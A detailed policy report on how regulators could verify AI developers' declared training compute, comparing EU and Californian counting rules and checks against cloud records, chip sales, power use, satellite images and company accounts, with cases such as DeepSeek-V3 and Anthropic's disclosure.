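Larger disagreements come from what people decide to count. The Commission wants developers to include the compute used to generate synthetic training text, meaning text written by another model, if that text isn't publicly accessible. This includes samples they later discarded. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6×10²⁴ FLOP. To get one trillion of those tokens, the developer had a 400-billion-parameter model generate 10 trillion and discarded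 the rest. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them took 8×10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total to 1.4×10²⁵. Erben and colleagues would leave out the 8×10²⁴ because the developer could reuse the text to train other models, though they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

The Commission also uses two definitions of training compute. When it assesses whether a model passes the systemic-risk threshold, it counts the cumulative total. For a model that isn't a systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributed to changing the parameters. Two figures for one model may therefore differ because they serve different legal purposes, and a regulator needs to know which definition each follows before comparing them.

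In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Under its guidelines, the Commission lets the developer exclude the compute that trained the teacher. In the earlier example, the final run took 9×10²⁴ FLOP and training the teacher took 2×10²⁴ FLOP. The developer's total would therefore stay below the threshold unless generating the teacher's outputs took more than another 10²⁴ FLOP.

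The simple formula can badly underestimate the compute used in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. It counts the compute used to train on tokens but not the compute used to generate them, which may be far greater. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017 that used 5.4×10¹³ FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it. Counting only the training would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. The gap is smaller for language models, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 20 per cent of its compute after pre-training, and they say that outsiders know little about how developers carry out this stage.

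### Rules for what to count

Casper and colleagues propose counting nearly all the compute a developer uses on a project, which would close most of these gaps. They reject three common reasons for leaving compute out: that the model could in theory have been developed without it, that it was not part of the final training run, or that nothing from it went into the final model.

| Activity | European Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
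|---|---|---|
| Recomputation to save memory | May leave out | Count |
| Training a teacher model | May leave out | Count, unless someone else released it openly |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, with discarded samples | Count |
| Failed experiments and dropped versions | May leave out if only the lessons carry over | Count |
| Safety testing | May leave out if purely diagnostic | May leave out if it only reduces risks to society |

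Their seven principles exempt other people's open models and datasets from this broad rule, partly because nobody may know how much compute went into those. A developer could abuse the exemption by releasing a half-finished model and then building on it, so Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the new project began. They also treat companies that formally collaborate on a model as one developer.

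A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute was used to generate them, so its itemised report could give a reasonable estimate. A claim that an activity only reduced risk could be hard to judge, because much safety training also makes a model more useful.

Casper and colleagues also propose a threshold for cost, which would give the regulator another figure to compare with the declared compute. A developer may not know how much compute it bought from an outside provider, but it has an invoice showing what it was charged. Cost is also hard to define, because it's unclear whether to include salaries and experiments. The researchers want regulators to update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

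A broad definition would make some checks easier because it counts failed attempts, experiments and recomputation, which chip-hours also include. Under the Commission's narrower rules, the regulator has to subtract exempt work from the chip-hours first, and it would normally rely on the developer to say how much there was. But if one experiment helps with three later models, a broad definition requires the developer to decide how much of the experiment's compute to count towards each. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity of this kind will remain.

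### When the developer supplies every input

Erben and colleagues concede that comparing the formulas can't detect fraud, because the regulator takes all the inputs from the developer. A developer that gave a consistent set of false figures would pass. Checking the figures directly would require access to the hardware. In the terms used earlier, c is close to 1, so a match is weak evidence that the developer hasn't falsified everything. The test is better at finding careless mistakes and false figures that nobody has made consistent with the rest of the paperwork.

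Very close agreement isn't reassuring either, because honest estimates by the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Identical totals suggest that somebody calculated one from the other. That may be legitimate, but the regulator should then treat them as a single figure.

Erben and colleagues reply that each additional approach makes under-reporting harder. This depends on where the extra figures come from. Five figures that the developer calculated from one total are no better a check than the total alone. But if a declaration is false, and each of five figures has an independent 20 per cent chance of contradicting a fact that outsiders can establish, the chance that at least one will do so is 67 per cent.

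Outsiders can check several of Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B against other facts. Meta released the model, so anyone can count its parameters, which leaves the number of tokens as the main unknown in the simple formula. The 30.84 million chip-hours Meta reported would take 16,384 chips about 78 days of continuous work, which fits between the end of 2023, when the training data stops, and the release in July 2024. NVIDIA publishes a test of how fast this model trains, so others with enough chips can check whether the utilisation is realistic. Many developers keep their models' parameters and design secret, so a regulator would have to ask them for both.

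Detailed records are harder to invent than averages but also harder to read. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour, and they suggest that regulators accept average figures instead of a log for each chip. As a compromise, a regulator could take averages for the whole run and full logs for a few days it chooses. A developer that falsified its figures would then need logs that fit its averages on any day the regulator might pick, and more of its staff would have to keep the falsification secret.

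Some false figures would pass all of these checks. The developer in the last section revised its utilisation to 29 per cent to offset a higher chip count, and 29 per cent is an ordinary value. To test it, somebody would have to run the same training code on the same type of chip and measure the speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes repeating parts of declared workloads in this way. This would require a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, which the paper calls "a tall order".

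## Checking declared compute against cloud providers' records

The developer supplied every figure used in the last section's two formulas. When a developer rents its chips, though, the cloud company also counts the chip-hours so it can charge for them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much one could learn about a customer's work from such records without reading the customer's code or data.

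### What providers already record

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and conducted six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already collect most of what a regulator would need.

| Record | Why the provider has it | What it shows | How far the customer can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, login locations | Billing and fraud prevention | Who is renting | A lot, since the customer supplies much of it |
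| Chips requested and hours of use | Billing | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Maintenance | Whether the chips worked together, and how hard | Only by changing how the job runs, which makes it less efficient |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Performance monitoring, at some providers | Roughly how many operations the chips performed | Only by changing how the job runs |
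| Code, data and model settings | Providers don't normally inspect or keep these | Which model the customer trained, and on what | Completely |

No major provider publishes exactly how it measures usage for its invoices, so a regulator would have to learn each provider's method before comparing figures.

### From a customer's name to a ceiling on its compute

The check starts with the customer's identity. Few companies rent enough chips to train the most advanced models, so a provider can investigate each of them thoroughly. Banks do this with high-risk customers and sometimes commission intelligence reports to find out who ultimately owns them. Once the regulator knows whose account it is, it can link the account to a declared run, as described earlier.

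The provider then has to find the cluster, the group of connected machines that did the work. It can start with the customers who had enough chips. The hardware formula gives about 38,000 H100s for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, while Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000. Network records show which machines could have worked on the same job, and traffic in and out of the cluster can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part.

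Next, the provider classifies the work. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between machines and little internet traffic. They suggest that customers declare in advance what they intend to run. The provider can test that declaration with simple thresholds or a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples. If the result is uncertain, a person investigates.

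After that, the provider calculates how much computing the cluster could have done, and the regulator compares the result with the declaration.

Suppose the billing records show that a developer rented 100,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so at full speed the chips could have performed 7.8×10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would have performed 3.1×10²⁶ FLOP.

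If the developer has told investors that this run took 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the record shows that the claim is false, provided utilisation was 40 per cent. If nobody has measured utilisation, the regulator can calculate how high it would have to be for the claim to be true, which here is 64 per cent, just above the usual range. A claim of 3.5×10²⁶ would require only 45 per cent, so the regulator couldn't reject it without a measurement. A claim above 7.8×10²⁶ is impossible at any utilisation, unless the run used a number format in which the chips are faster.

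The same record is much less useful for detecting an understatement. Suppose the developer declares 0.9×10²⁶, just under the three American states' threshold. A run of that size would have occupied the cluster for 26 of the 90 days, and a run of 3×10²⁶ for 87 days. The bill is the same in both cases, so a match with it doesn't help distinguish them (a likelihood ratio of 1), however honest and exact the provider is.

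Telling the two runs apart requires establishing what the chips did for the rest of the time. Compute accounting does this by adding up all verified uses of a set of chips and comparing the sum with the amount of computation the chips could have done. In this example, the provider would have to attribute at least 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP, about two-thirds of the total, to other work to bring the maximum compute that could have gone to training down to the threshold.

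Measurements can replace the assumed utilisation. Chips have built-in counters of the instructions they execute. Memory traffic, network traffic and power use allow rougher estimates, though power use does not rise in proportion to computing, so each type of chip needs its own calibration. Heim and colleagues point out that even a measured total is only an upper limit, because some of the operations may have been for another job.

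### Telling training from other work

In older research that Heim and colleagues review, classifiers reached 95 per cent accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups, so the accuracy could be lower in a commercial data centre. Heim and colleagues also thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high, given the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

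Two papers from 2026 report better figures. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the power, temperature and memory readings that NVIDIA's chips provide as standard. Across nine types of chip, their classifier identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy and mistook other work for training 3.06 per cent of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single chip. They distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in the classifier's training data.

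A power meter for a whole data centre may also be enough to detect training. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and their power use rises and falls accordingly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used this rhythm to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in simulated power data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Their method would also flag other work with a similar rhythm. None of the three teams tested its method on a real cluster of thousands of chips.

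If these error rates hold at that scale, the provider could distinguish 0.9×10²⁶ FLOP from 3×10²⁶. Suppose the developer honestly declares 0.9×10²⁶ and used the remaining 2.2×10²⁶ for other work. If the provider misclassified 3.06 per cent of that work as training, its estimate would be about 0.97×10²⁶, still below the threshold. But an honest declaration of 0.95×10²⁶ would produce an estimate of 1.02×10²⁶, just above it. A mismatch of this size near a threshold would justify asking questions but would be weak evidence for a fine.

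Some inference, such as generating private synthetic training text, counts towards training compute under the European Commission's guidelines, so even a perfect classifier wouldn't settle what the developer should have declared. A provider could correctly report that 2.2×10²⁶ FLOP were used for inference, and some of that might still belong in the declaration. The regulator would have to ask the developer what the inference was for, and the provider normally couldn't confirm the answer without reading customer data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge.

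### Rules for identifying customers

The United States came close to requiring cloud companies to do part of this work. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American providers would identify and report foreign customers that trained large models. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to report their own runs above that threshold, and owners of clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' locations. The 100,000 chips in the example have a combined peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second.

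Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported identity checks on customers above a compute threshold. They argued that the scheme need not intrude further on customers' privacy, because providers already measure usage for billing. They also wanted providers to report every six months how much computing they sold to each region, so that the government would notice unusual growth below the threshold.

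According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have imposed identification, monitoring and reporting duties on American providers and their foreign resellers. A provider would have had to file a report once it had "knowledge" that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large model with potential for use in cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included awareness of a high probability, which the department could infer from wilful blindness, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by deliberately ignoring its own records.

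President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the part of the proposal about AI training. The identification duties were also based on a 2021 order about cyberattacks, but they didn't take effect either. The legal archive AGORA lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy collected in March 2025.

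A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computing in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit works out at about 760 H100s, or about 2 per cent of the number needed for the 10²⁶ run described above.

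Data centre operators therefore have a strong reason to find out who owns their customers and add up the computing each one gets. The rule also combines the computing at linked sites, as a regulator checking a training run would want. But the new licence duty depends on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of what the customer runs, so it gives operators no reason to classify the work of OpenAI or Anthropic.

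### Getting the records to the regulator

The EU would often have to ask for records held in another country. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. To get them, the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or reach agreements with other governments, above all the United States. A cloud provider could also face contradictory orders from the country where it has its headquarters and the country where its machines are.

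Governments have reasons to distrust such agreements. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to help its intelligence services when told to. Heim and colleagues expect both the United States and China to be tempted to misuse any access they gain through an oversight scheme. If only one country imposed such a scheme, customers could move their work elsewhere.

Cloud contracts are another obstacle. Providers promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except when they need to keep the machines running or the law compels them. That promise usually doesn't cover billing and power records, and European privacy law mainly protects individuals rather than companies. Still, the size and timing of a training run are commercially sensitive, and detailed readings from each chip might reveal something about the data. Providers would need to state in their contracts what they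 collect and who may see it.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could limit the data it shares by comparing the records itself and contacting the government only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects honest customers, but if the regulator hears nothing, it can't tell whether the provider found no mismatch, didn't check, or found one and didn't report it. A short confirmation of every declared run, with the total chip-hours, would give the regulator something to verify while revealing little more about the customer.

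Erben and colleagues consider a voluntary approach in which developers ask their cloud providers for data to prove compliance. This avoids most of the legal difficulty because the customer has agreed. But it also lets the developer choose which accounts to reveal, so the regulator should insist on totals for every account the corporate group holds and have the provider send them directly. The check is weaker when a developer spreads work over several providers, since each provider's records cover only its own share.

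### Who keeps the log

A provider's records are good evidence only if the provider is willing to contradict its customer. The companies had disclosed the arrangements below by the end of 2025, except for SpaceX's takeover of xAI in 2026.

| How the developer gets its computing | Examples | Who writes the log | What the log keeper would lose by contradicting the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs its own data centres | Google, Meta and xAI; Microsoft and Amazon for their own models | The developer | As much as the developer, because they are the same company |
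| Rents from an investor | OpenAI from Microsoft; Anthropic from Amazon and Google | The cloud company | Rent, and part of the value of its stake |
| Rents from a company with no large stake in it | OpenAI from CoreWeave | The cloud company | Rent, until it finds another customer |
| Helps to finance or commission a site | OpenAI through the Stargate venture with SoftBank and Oracle; Anthropic with Fluidstack | Whoever operates the machines | The contract for a site built around one customer |

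Most large developers use more than one of these arrangements, and they change suppliers often. A regulator therefore has to find out where each run took place, rather than give each company a single grade for independence.

Cloud providers have a reason to count chip-hours correctly because they bill for them. But a customer that reserves a cluster for a year pays the same whether it trains one model or ten, so neither side has a commercial reason to care how the log describes the work. Invoices are therefore reliable evidence of how many chips the customer had, and so of the most compute it could have used from that provider, but they are much weaker evidence of how it used them.

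Some providers rent "bare metal" machines, on which the customer is responsible for all the software. The provider still controls the network and can measure the machines' power use, but readings from inside the machines may come from the customer.

How much a provider would lose by reporting a customer depends on demand for chips. Suppose it rents 100,000 chips to one developer at $2 an hour each, or about $1.75 billion a year. If the developer left and the chips stood idle for three months, the provider would lose about $430 million. If other developers were waiting for chips, it might lose almost nothing. The maximum first fine in the three states is $1 million, which equals five hours' rent on those chips, and the developer would pay it.

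If the provider also owns 10 per cent of the developer, which is worth $500 billion, and the scandal lowers that value by 1 per cent, the provider loses another $500 million. Business from waiting customers wouldn't make up for that loss. Heim and colleagues think linked companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress in AI. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024, though over competition rather than false reporting.

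Cloud providers also have reasons not to falsify logs for their tenants. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell models that compete with their tenants' models, so they might gain if a regulator held a tenant back. The provider's staff would also have to keep a false log secret. It isn't obvious which of these pressures is stronger, and nobody has tested this the way Duflo and colleagues tested Gujarat's auditors.

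The answer matters because, as calculated earlier, even a 5 per cent chance that a provider would make its log fit a dishonest customer's declaration roughly halves the likelihood ratio for a match.

When the developer owns the data centre, no separate cloud provider holds records that could be used to check its claims. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that cloud records may be less valuable in this case, and Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover companies that describe their usage as internal. But if a company such as Meta has to log its own usage, the log still isn't independent. Gargiulo and Kulp note that software under the operator's control reads the chips' built-in sensors, so a regulator would have to trust the operator for those figures too. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found that outside monitoring can also fail without warning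 if the operator has corrupted the reference recordings that the monitor compares with later readings.

Some internal records would still be worth requesting, such as maintenance logs, capacity plans and charges between departments. The company needs these to run its data centres, and staff may have written them long before anyone chose a figure to declare. As with other records the developer controls, a mismatch with the declared figure would be strong evidence that the figure is wrong, but a match would be only weak evidence that it is right unless someone had secured copies early (a later section covers tamper-resistant logs).

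Heim and colleagues propose whistleblower schemes, licences for cloud companies, limits on the closest partnerships, and direct inspections for developers with their own data centres. Licences and limits on partnerships could make a rented cluster's log more independent, but they wouldn't help check a company that trains on its own chips. An inspector there would have to take readings from equipment the developer doesn't control, such as a probe on the power supply. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require physical access to the machines and probably a continuous presence on site.

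## Checking declared compute against chip sales, electricity, satellite images and accounts

A developer that trains on its own chips has no cloud provider to log the work, but it still has to buy the chips, power and house them, and enter the cost in its accounts. Somebody outside the company usually has a record of each step. A regulator has to convert these records of chips, electricity and money into FLOP. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported more than 250,000 chips and about 360 megawatts of active power in its 2025 prospectus. That is roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

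The table uses this figure to show how a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would appear in each record. It assumes H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Record | Who writes it | How 10²⁶ FLOP would appear | Main source of error | Developer's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and export licences | Chip makers, resellers, customs | 100,000 chips, busy for 29 days | How busy the chips were | Little after the sale |
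| Electricity bills | The utility | 97 gigawatt-hours | Chip type, utilisation, other work on the site | Little, unless it generates its own power |
| Building and air permits | The developer applies, an agency approves | Not at all; permits limit the size of the site | The developer may build less than it asked for | Considerable, since it writes the application |
| Satellite and thermal images | Imaging companies, then analysts | Not at all; images show the size of the site | Estimating power from visible equipment | Little over the image, more over the statements analysts add to it |
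| Company accounts | The developer, with an auditor it pays | About $140 million | Prices, and categories that mix training with other work | Considerable, within accounting rules |

Utilisation affects every conversion. At 20 per cent, the 97 gigawatt-hours would have produced half as much computing, and at 60 per cent, one and a half times as much.

### Chip sales

Chip makers record what they ship because they want to be paid, and a buyer can't easily change those records later, just as Iraq couldn't change its suppliers' records of the growth media it had bought. But the first buyer is often a server maker or a cloud company, so the chip maker's records may not show which developer uses the chips. NVIDIA's annual reports give the revenue share of its largest customers without naming them. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so no sale takes place when either company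 trains a model on them.

Ten thousand H100s running for a year at 40 per cent utilisation could perform about 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP. Sales records can't show whether a developer used that compute to train one model above the American states' threshold, to train a dozen models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, or only to answer customers' questions.

Like a cloud bill, the record is more useful for disproving an exaggerated claim, but the regulator also has to know that the developer didn't rent additional chips.

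### Electricity and permits

Under the same assumptions, a kilowatt-hour supplies enough energy for about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The developer that declared 9×10²⁴ FLOP would have used about 9 gigawatt-hours. If the true total was 1.05×10²⁵, it would have used about 1.5 gigawatt-hours more, which a 100-megawatt site consumes in 15 hours. The utility's meter is accurate enough to register the difference, but an auditor couldn't tell from a monthly bill whether the extra electricity went to this run, another experiment or cooling during a hot week.

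Utilities generally keep their customers' consumption confidential. Outsiders therefore rely on building permits, air permits and requests for grid connections, which are more often public. These documents set limits on a site but don't show how much electricity it uses. A developer may ask for more capacity than it needs to avoid having to apply again if it expands later.

A permit application is less independent than a meter reading because it comes from the developer. But the developer wrote it for a different official, often before planning the model in question, so it would have had little reason to make the application agree with a compute figure.

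### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the capacity of large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Nearly all the power that chips draw turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove it. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the power and then the number of chips.

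Each step adds some error. Suppose the power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the chips' computing per watt by another 1.5, and their utilisation by a factor of two. If these errors are independent, the estimate of the site's total computation could be off by a factor of about 2.5. Estimating the share used for one model would add further error.

The type of chip matters especially for comparisons between countries. Huawei's best chips use more energy than NVIDIA's for the same work. An analyst who could see only a site's cooling equipment and assumed the site used NVIDIA chips would therefore overestimate its computing capacity if the chips were Huawei's.

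Estimates from satellite images can also rely on company statements, for instance to identify the chips in a data center. To keep the estimate independent of the developer, the regulator should ask for a version based only on images, even if it is rough.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a "less robust" supplement to its six main verification methods, which rely on chips, separate monitoring devices and people.

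### The gas turbines in Memphis

Thermal images contradicted a statement about how many gas turbines were running at an AI data centre. In 2024 xAI began operating its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines supplying much of the power. In January 2025 it applied for an air permit for 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines, published aerial photographs showing 35, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. The city's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running and the rest were in storage. The group then released thermal images in which 33 of the 35 were giving off heat.

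The thermal image showed whether the turbines were on, which was the point in dispute. Neither the mayor nor xAI could influence the heat reading except by turning them off. Whether running them was legal was a separate question, because local officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit in its first year. The county approved 15 turbines that July.

The images showed much less about computing. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, 420 megawatts could run 300,000 chips, and the 247 megawatts from the 15 turbines in the application could run about 176,000. But a hot turbine may be running at part load or on standby, and the site also drew power from the grid. xAI was claiming about 200,000 chips at the time, which would need 280 megawatts. The images were consistent with that number, but also with a considerably higher or lower one.

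### What accounts can add

Publicly traded companies must publish audited accounts, and American law penalises false statements to investors. That makes the total reliable, but auditors look only for errors large enough to matter to an investor. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, so nobody would notice if it were missing from the accounts of a company that spends billions on computing.

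The accounts also spread the cost of a purchased chip over several years, so a year's spending doesn't show how much the developer used its chips that year. A developer that rents from one of its investors may pay a special price. Suppliers' filings can help, because suppliers have to report to their own investors. For example, CoreWeave's prospectus shows that Microsoft provided 62 per cent of the company's revenue in 2024.

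Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Even if a developer's filing gave its exact spending on computing, that total would cover all its models, experiments and customers together. If the total were $10 billion, it would buy about 7.2×10²⁷ FLOP at $2 per chip-hour, enough for 72 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

The regulator would then need to know what share of the compute went to training. Anthropic publishes a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. If a developer put a tenth of the 7.2×10²⁷ into final training runs for eight models, the runs would average 0.9×10²⁶, just under the state threshold. But one model could have taken 3×10²⁶ and the others 0.6×10²⁶ each. Neither the total from audited accounts nor the share reported by the developer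 would reveal the large run.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The argument over DeepSeek-V3 shows how an estimate of a company's computing capacity can appear to refute a figure that it doesn't test. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek put the model's training cost at $5.576 million. It calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, not by adding up bills, and stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

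In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion. These estimates are compatible with the $5.6 million DeepSeek declared for its training run, though many people took them as evidence that the figure was false. The declared run used 2,048 chips for about 57 days, which is about a twenty-fourth of the chip-hours that 50,000 chips could have supplied in that time.

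The declared chip-hours fit the model. DeepSeek released V3, so anyone can confirm that it uses 37 billion parameters per token, but the figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens comes only from DeepSeek. With these two numbers, the simple formula gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at 33 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed over the declared chip-hours. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so utilisation against that peak was only about 17 per cent. That is slightly low and gives no sign that DeepSeek left out chip-hours.

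The $5.6 million figure is believable as the price of one training run, but it is not a useful estimate of what it cost to develop the ability to do that run. Purchase records could establish the size of the chip fleet, which is relevant to the development cost. Checking the price of the run itself would require the logs of the 2,048 chips.

### Anthropic's statement about Claude

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in a post on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, he said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute. Some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier of what AI can do.

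One outsider, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, had guessed higher. Nesov put the Opus 4 series at 3×10²⁶ FLOP, based partly on the profit Anthropic was likely to make from serving the models. Nesov revised this guess in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post about McCandlish's disclosure. Nesov now assumes 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and 60 training tokens per parameter instead of 120. With the simple formula, the old assumptions give 3.0×10²⁶ FLOP and the new ones give 0.7×10²⁶.

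The revised estimate agrees with McCandlish because Nesov changed the assumptions to make it agree, so it can't count as confirmation. The old estimate isn't much evidence against McCandlish either, since two plausible changes of assumption cut it by three-quarters.

Physical records are no better at revealing understated compute. A site drawing one gigawatt could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. If a model declared at 10²⁶ FLOP had taken 3×10²⁶, the difference would be eight more days at such a site, or roughly $280 million of chip time. Anthropic has ordinary uses for that much computing, including serving customers, so its chip orders, power supply and accounts could look the same in either case, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1.

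*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, argues that total training compute has become a poor guide to capability because better algorithms now account for most of the gains. This also makes it harder for a regulator to estimate compute from capability measures such as pretraining loss.

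Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the compute used for reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, although o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4o only 127. The difference in scores came from later training.

Logs of individual jobs, linked to a named model and all its earlier versions, could settle the matter. Anthropic has these logs, and its cloud providers may have some of them. California may eventually require outside checks at this stage. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends mandatory independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

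Anthropic has an incentive to report a low figure, which would make the company look efficient and can place a model outside the state definition. But since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. This makes an invented figure less likely, but it's only a reason to trust the person who gave the figure and doesn't verify the figure itself.

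### Does the law count single runs?

The Chinese report on Kaplan's article says the disclosure concerns single training runs. California's law also counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to the original run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). According to backslashN, a follow-up post confirmed that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, which brings it close to the legal measure.

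The compute of the largest single run and the cumulative total could still differ if a new version continues training an old one. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI work this way, and that Claude Fable 5.2 is a further-trained Fable 5.0. Suppose an original run takes 7×10²⁵ FLOP and each of two later versions adds 2×10²⁵. No run exceeds 7×10²⁵, but the third version's cumulative total is 1.1×10²⁶, which passes the threshold. Anyone checking the claim has to ask whether each Claude figure counts compute from the start of training or only from the previous version onward.

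Compute used for experiments or for generating training text is harder to classify. Kaplan lists both among the main uses of compute, but California's counting rule mentions neither. The European Commission counts compute used to generate private synthetic data, so a Claude model could correctly have a higher total under the Commission's rules than under California's.

In the statutory text reproduced by CounselStack, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a single model above 10²⁶. The law can therefore cover Anthropic even if nearly all its models are below that threshold. Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models may well have exceeded it, which is consistent with McCandlish's statement because he said only "most".

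### Finding clusters that nobody declared

An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of 2.5 is too rough to distinguish a run of 0.9×10²⁵ FLOP from one of 1.5×10²⁵, but it is good enough to reveal an undeclared data centre. If a developer has declared no computing at a site and satellite images show cooling equipment for 140 megawatts, the regulator can tell that the declaration is incomplete without calculating the site's compute precisely.

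Physical and trade records are better for checking whether a declaration is complete than whether it is correct. Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks: accounting for the use of known data centres and making sure there are no hidden ones. Satellite images, permits and sales records help with the second. A regulator that finds a site this way still needs job records to establish who operates the chips and what they have been used for, because the chips may be running ordinary cloud services or finished models.

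Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips, while developers can increasingly train one model across many inconspicuous sites. They suggest that inspectors count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Subtracting the chips counted from the chips shipped would then give the number unaccounted for.

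Such a ledger has to be nearly complete. Suppose manufacturers have shipped five million H100s and inspectors have located 98 per cent of them. The other 100,000 may be broken, in transit or in warehouses, but if they were all working together they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

Lower thresholds make the search much harder. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s and 45 megawatts, as much power as a large industrial site uses. A 90-day run at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold that Anthropic recommends takes about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts. Many ordinary data centres use more power than that, and 3,200 chips are less than 0.1 per cent of the five million in the example.

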